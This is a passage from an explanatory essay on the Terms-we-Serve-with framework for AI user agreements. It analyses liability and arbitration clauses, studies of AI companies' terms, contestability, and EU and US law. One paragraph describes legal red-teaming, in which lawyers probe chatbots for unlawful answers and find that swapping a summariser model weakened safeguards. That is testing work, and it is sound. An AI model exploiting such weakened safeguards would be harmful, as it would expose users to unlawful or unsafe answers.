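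It is hard to find anyone the clause would apply to. Damages mostly compensate people for harm, so a person who can't show any harm usually has nothing to claim. The clause might stop an occasional demand for punitive damages by someone who had lost nothing, but courts would rarely grant one anyway. The company would therefore be giving up almost all of its protection. Rakova may want that, but a company's lawyers would notice, and deleting the clause would be simpler.

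A small non-profit would have good reason to hesitate before accepting unlimited liability. It provides the service for free, and one serious injury claim could close it, leaving its other users without the service. A cap on damages or donor-funded insurance would be easier to accept, but the draft includes neither.

The clause would also help the woman less than it appears to, because taking away a company's defence doesn't prove the case against it. The draft doesn't state who must prove the harm, so under the usual rule she would have to. She would need to prove that the chatbot gave the wrong answer, that the organisation had been careless, and that she would otherwise have obtained an order in time and been safer for it. The last point would be very difficult to prove, since the organisation could argue that the attacker caused her injuries and might have ignored an order.

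She could fail even on the first point, because a survivor who has been careful may have no record of what the chatbot told her. Participants in the second round of workshops wanted advice on using Zuzi discreetly, and they warned that abusers might delete conversations. A clause requiring the organisation to keep a secure copy for her, and to show that it had tested the chatbot's legal answers, would help her more than a narrower exclusion of liability.

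Harm is easier to prove when the loss is financial. The Mozilla Foundation post mentions an Air Canada passenger whom the airline's chatbot misled about bereavement fares. The passenger had kept a screenshot, the loss was the difference between two fares, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Representational harms are much harder to prove, because someone whom a chatbot has demeaned with a stereotype may have no financial loss to show. Nothing in the draft indicates whether the insult itself would count as "demonstrable harm".

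### Arbitration or mediation

The next clause would send every dispute to "arbitration or mediation". A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but can't impose one, while an arbitrator hears the case in private and makes a decision that is normally binding. The 2023 article proposed only mediation. The draft clause adds arbitration and doesn't specify who chooses between them. If the company may choose, it can require arbitration, as American terms of service already commonly do.

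Consumer advocates have criticised such clauses for decades, mainly because companies combine them with a ban on class actions, in which many people sue together. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. Almost nobody would arbitrate over $30, but the US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce the company's ban on class proceedings. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, counted 1,847 arbitration disputes over three years in six markets for financial products, and found that class settlements over five years had covered at least 160 million people. The agency prohibited class-action waivers in consumer finance in 2017, but Congress overturned the rule within months.

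Defenders of arbitration reply, with some justification, that it is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and that members of a class often receive very little. The woman in the example might also prefer it because she could avoid describing the attack in open court. But private hearings also prevent other users from learning that the chatbot gives bad legal advice, which undermines TwSw's aim of collecting complaints so that people can see patterns in them.

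The draft doesn't ban class proceedings, but it doesn't guarantee them either. The US Supreme Court held in *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010) that parties can't be forced into class arbitration they haven't agreed to. If a model treated thousands of people slightly worse than others, each would therefore have to bring a separate claim, and most of those claims would be too small to pursue. Optional mediation, with the right to go to court if it failed, would fit the framework much better. The draft could also have let users choose arbitration after a dispute had begun, when they would know what was at stake.

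### Negotiating and refusing

Rakova offers users a way to avoid the arbitration clause. They could negotiate their terms through a third-party tool, including those on liability and disputes, and revisit them as circumstances changed. But a right to negotiate does not oblige the company to agree, so it could connect the tool, reject every proposal and still comply with the contract.

Individual bargaining also favours people with time, confidence and legal knowledge. A woman who opens a chatbot because her partner has threatened her will not negotiate its limitation of liability first. The original idea of co-constitution is more useful to her, because survivors' groups could settle fair terms before she needed them. Negotiating might also leave some users with less protection. The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms covers only terms that the parties have not individually negotiated,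 so a company could argue that a user who had bargained over a clause could no longer challenge it as unfair.

The last clause deals with users who don't want to negotiate or who refuse a particular term. The company "will allow for your voice to intervene on the reasons why" and will use the answers to improve its systems. It also promises a forum for repairing harm, and would ask for explicit consent before using what people said there in audits or bug bounties. That consent is a valuable protection for anyone describing abuse. But the clause does not release users from the term they refused or promise that they can keep using the service without it, so a user who explained why they rejected arbitration could still be bound by it.

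## User agreements and contesting AI since 2023

### Rakova's later work

In December 2023 Rakova announced Speculative F(r)iction, an online archive of ideas for giving people more say over generative AI. Writing for the Mozilla Foundation, she compared friction in AI products to speed bumps, which communities put on some shared roads but nobody wants on every street. To anticipate and repair the harms of language models, she also proposed treating user agreements as a kind of design fiction, the method used in the first Kwanele workshop. The project began with a panel discussion on 19 January 2024.

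An agreement used this way is an aid to discussion, and nobody has to keep the promises in it. In an essay for the online magazine Branch, Rakova wrote that she and her colleagues saw TwSw as complementing ordinary terms of service. That description leaves open which document would prevail if the two conflicted.

After the fellowship, Rakova joined the law firm DLA Piper, where she works on legal red-teaming and safety guardrails, according to *Bogdana Rakova*, her affiliate profile at Data & Society. In legal red-teaming, lawyers try to get a client's chatbot to produce answers that might break the law. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), a marketing paper that doesn't name Rakova, reports tests of a shopping assistant and of chatbots for patients and doctors. The testers found that replacing one component, such as the model that summarises text, could weaken safeguards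 the developers thought they had left unchanged.

This kind of testing could catch wrong legal advice before anyone relied on it, which no contract clause can do. But the client commissions the tests to reduce its own legal risk, and the firm describes no role for the people who will use the chatbot. Rakova does not appear to have published further research on the Terms-we-Serve-with framework in 2025 or 2026.

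### AI companies' terms in 2025

Abeba Birhane, another fellow in Rakova's cohort, has since studied user agreements too. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, which she wrote with Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), examines the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they appeared to customers in the European Union on 6 November 2025. Two annotators read each service's documents separately, using a list of 59 questions. In 57 cases only one of the two recorded an answer, and in another 29 their answers differed. An annotator with experience of legal documents then resolved the differences with each pair. If annotators with a checklist disagree this often, ordinary customers have little chance of understanding the terms on a first reading.

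All six companies give no assurance about the quality or accuracy of the service, even to paying users. They give 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but may change the service without notice. They make users liable for their prompts and the model's outputs, and accept no liability for either. Pandit and colleagues object that the company controls the model, the filters and the hidden instructions it adds to each prompt. A user can only reword the request, but may lose their account if the model produces a prohibited output.

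Five of the six companies state in their terms that they train models on users' conversations unless the user opts out. Google's terms don't cover this, though earlier researchers found similar provisions in its privacy policy. Anthropic may still train on an opted-out user's conversation if the user rates it with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so users who report a bad answer this way give up some privacy. Every company except DeepSeek also prohibits customers from training models on the outputs, although customers hold the rights to those outputs and bear the liability for them.

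The study covers only documents that the companies declare part of the contract, so it would miss a promise on a help page. Several companies have since revised their terms, but a preliminary check by Pandit and colleagues found that important problems remained. A Loyal Agents survey of the terms for four consumer products, including ChatGPT's from January 2026, also found that the terms left the risk with users and that paying made little difference.

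*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), a larger American study, covers disputes in more detail. It analysed the terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. Of these, 84.9% had clauses that purport to rule out negligence claims, and 96.5% let one side change the terms without the other's consent. Seventy-five required users to cover the company's losses in certain circumstances, such as a copyright claim over something the user had uploaded. Only two companies promised to cover users if the model's output infringed someone's copyright. One set of terms sent disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", California, which does not exist.

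Some results were better than the authors expected. About 55% of the products had arbitration clauses and 51% had class-action waivers, compared with roughly two-thirds for each in a broader study of online terms. Most of the arbitration clauses also let users go to a small-claims court. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) found that five large providers varied substantially in how strict their terms were.

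The findings of Pandit's group and of Newman and Sawicki allow a rough comparison with the five dimensions of TwSw, though neither team set out to test for them. Co-constitution is missing, since the companies write the terms and can change them. Refusal exists in a weak form, because users can opt out of training or leave when the terms change. The nearest thing to a complaints process is human review of account suspensions, which four of the six companies in the European study offer. This helps users accused of breaking the rules but not those harmed by the chatbot. Mistral, the maker of Le Chat, prohibits the "customer" from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law requires it, but does not make clear whether this applies to individual consumers.

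Neither study reports any commitment to disclosure-centered mediation. On friction, Rakova and her co-authors wanted companies to rethink the clauses that put the blame for failures on users.

The American figures also show a risk in adding a TwSw agreement to ordinary terms. Newman and Sawicki found merger clauses, which cancel promises made outside the contract, in 67.4% of the products. If a company and a group of survivors agreed on a complaints procedure, and each user then clicked to accept standard terms containing such a clause, the company could argue that the procedure was no longer binding. To be safe, the agreement would have to state that it overrides the standard terms, and the company would have to give up its power to change the agreement on its own.

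### What people should be able to contest

Rakova applies contestability to the whole life cycle of an AI system, including the data behind it, because much of the harm starts before any decision about a particular person. For example, a university student may object to exam-proctoring software itself, even if it never flags them for cheating. Rakova and colleagues count content policies and non-disclosure agreements among the contracts that can deny people a way to contest algorithmic failures.

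Some philosophers and computer scientists now define contestability much more narrowly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define it as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on getting a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Justifying a model takes statistical expertise, so they assign that work to developers and institutions. The affected person contests the decision, and a layperson must be able to use the information provided.

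Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) narrow the term for a similar reason in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They think technical researchers have neglected contestability because nobody had defined it precisely enough to build tools for it. Their definition compares three versions of a decision. The ideal version depends on a fact that nobody can yet observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. In the second, the bank approves the loan if the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's correct details, exceeds a threshold the bank has chosen. The third is the bank's actual decision, based on its model's estimate and whatever details it has on file.

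Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and an applicant's correct details imply 86%. The bank has recorded her salary wrongly, so its model estimates 74% and rejects her. The rejection is "epistemically contestable" because it conflicts with the bank's own standard. It would be "normatively contestable" if she would in fact have repaid, whatever the probabilities.

Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that should make the bank reconsider. The applicant can show that a recorded detail is wrong, that the bank ignored information that would change the result, such as a signed contract for a better job, or that other models, just as well supported by the data, would have approved her. Common explanation tools provide weaker grounds. She might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. Even if that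 seems absurd, they argue, it shows only that the model goes wrong for somebody like her, not necessarily for her.

The narrow definition has a practical advantage, because decision-makers have less room to argue when they are held to standards they already accept. But it excludes challenges to those standards, so the applicant can't use it to argue that the 80% threshold is unfair or that the bank shouldn't be using a model at all. The definition also fits chatbots poorly. When a chatbot gives a woman wrong advice about protection orders, there is no decision to revoke. She needs redress, and the advice needs to be corrected for the next user.

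The disagreement is partly about words, since Huang and Grote don't deny that someone should scrutinise the whole system. The remaining disagreement is over whether affected people should take part in that scrutiny or leave it to experts. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) takes the broader view, calling for impartial review and for remedies that change the rules as well as individual outcomes. But Abiri also argues that even fair private procedures can't give a company rightful authority over the public. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, can improve how the company moderates speech without justifying Meta's power to moderate it. Co-writing the terms would answer some of this criticism, provided affected people had some say in who represented them.

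### How organisations respond when people contest AI

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people challenge AI without a contract designed to help them. They selected 43 cases in which people had made specific demands of an organisation, drawing on incident databases, earlier research and the news. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' organisations and, in some cases, regulators who lacked the power to enforce their decisions. They complained, sued, protested and campaigned. Many began with one bad output or decision and went on to challenge the system's design or how the organisation ran it, which supports Rakova's broad view of contestability.

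Pi and colleagues group the organisations' responses into six strategies: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who may challenge them and where, defending the algorithm, withholding information, and making small or slow concessions. Air Canada denied responsibility by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The hiring-software company Workday argued that employers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions. The court rejected Workday's argument, but the case remains unresolved.

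A case at NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, closely resembles the situation that TwSw's complaint dimension addresses. When a user reported harmful advice from NEDA's chatbot, a vice-president accused the user of making it up. NEDA acknowledged the problem only after other evidence emerged and public pressure grew, and then shut the chatbot down. The case shows that an organisation with a caring mission can respond as defensively as a large company. An independent archive of complaints might have made the first report harder to dismiss.

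Some challenges led to compensation for individuals, new laws or the withdrawal of a system, while others achieved almost nothing. British students got their exam grades corrected and the grading algorithm withdrawn within the year. It helped that the harm was obvious and that teachers' assessments were an easy alternative. People in Idaho spent fourteen years challenging an algorithm's cuts to their Medicaid support. The state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, so they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula, but the state still had not fully carried it out in 2026.

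The 43 cases show which obstacles recur, but not how often challenges succeed, because Pi and her co-authors chose them for variety and relied on public records, which largely leave out quiet settlements and abandoned complaints. A company's own contract can help with some of the obstacles. If Idaho's claimants could have enforced a promise to disclose how the formula worked, they might have avoided the argument over trade secrets. A clause accepting responsibility for a chatbot's answers would have blocked Air Canada's defence.

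But organisations also use contracts to limit challenges. Pi and colleagues note that companies often use terms of service to steer disputes to jurisdictions that favour them. Job applicants rejected by Workday's software may not be parties to its contract with the employer. In the Idaho case, somebody still had to make the state comply after the challengers won. A company that agreed to TwSw voluntarily could also fail to keep its promises unless an outside body could enforce them and users had the money to approach it.

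### Law and terms offered by users

Law can provide that enforcement without the company's consent, and it also changes what companies put in their contracts. Both the American and the European studies cover OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms. Their American terms send most disputes to individual arbitration, although OpenAI lets users opt out within 30 days. Their European terms apply local law and don't restrict where users can bring a dispute. The most likely explanation is EU consumer law, which treats compulsory arbitration as potentially unfair and protects users even though they didn't help write the terms.

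In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should have a legal right to contest significant AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right could prescribe detailed procedures or set a general standard, and it could guarantee only a hearing or also define what counts as a wrong decision. The EU already has a general standard in Article 22 of its data protection regulation, which, as Huang and Grote point out, gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to human intervention and "to contest the decision". The article still applies if an employee merely rubber-stamps the model's output, but not if a person with authority to change the decision has actually reviewed it. It also doesn't cover most chatbot conversations, because they involve no decision about the user.

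The EU AI Act adds two rights, both due to apply from August 2026. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. This resembles TwSw's complaint dimension, except that complaints go to a public authority rather than a forum the company chooses. The article does not provide for compensation. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain harmful decisions made with the help of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027. The right to an explanation would be less useful during such a delay, because companies would not yet have to keep all the records that a good explanation depends on.

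Rakova's project had placed some hope in another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. That would have made it easier to prove what caused the harm, which is the hardest part of a claim against a chatbot's provider. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and did so later that year.

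A revised Product Liability Directive preserves part of the idea. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. Courts can order disclosure and, in difficult cases, presume a defect or a causal link. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. For physical injury and recognised psychological harm, this is considerably stronger than Rakova's model clause on liability. But the directive does not cover discrimination or insult, so someone demeaned by a chatbot would still need another law or a contract like TwSw.

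Newman and Sawicki want American lawmakers to make certain one-sided terms void. They doubt that better consent procedures would achieve much. They note that companies often keep unenforceable clauses because users believe them, so they also suggest penalties for companies that combine many such terms. Such a law would remove bad clauses from every contract at once, whereas companies have to be persuaded to adopt TwSw one at a time. But making a clause void doesn't create a complaints process or give affected people any influence over the system.

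IEEE 7012, a technical standard known as MyTerms that was completed around the start of 2026, lets individuals present their own privacy terms to a website instead of accepting the website's. They choose an agreement from a list kept by a neutral organisation, their software sends it, and the company accepts or declines. Both sides keep a record. The standard agreements spare users the individual bargaining that Rakova's model clauses would require, and because software handles the exchange, users needn't read a new document for every site.

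These terms are machine-readable, like the computable contracts in Rakova's first plan, but they cover personal data rather than wrong advice or compensation. The standard doesn't oblige any company to accept them, and a large AI company has little reason to do so while users keep clicking through its own terms.

### Uptake of the framework

No company or regulator appears to have adopted TwSw, and Kwanele remains the only organisation known to have tried it. Rakova's ideas have not become a standard reference in research on AI contracts either. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, a paper by Pandit and colleagues, addresses the same imbalance between companies and users, but none of its 34 references is about TwSw. In October 2025 the group submitted an early version of the paper to the European Commission's consultation on a Digital Fairness Act, which is expected to update EU consumer law.
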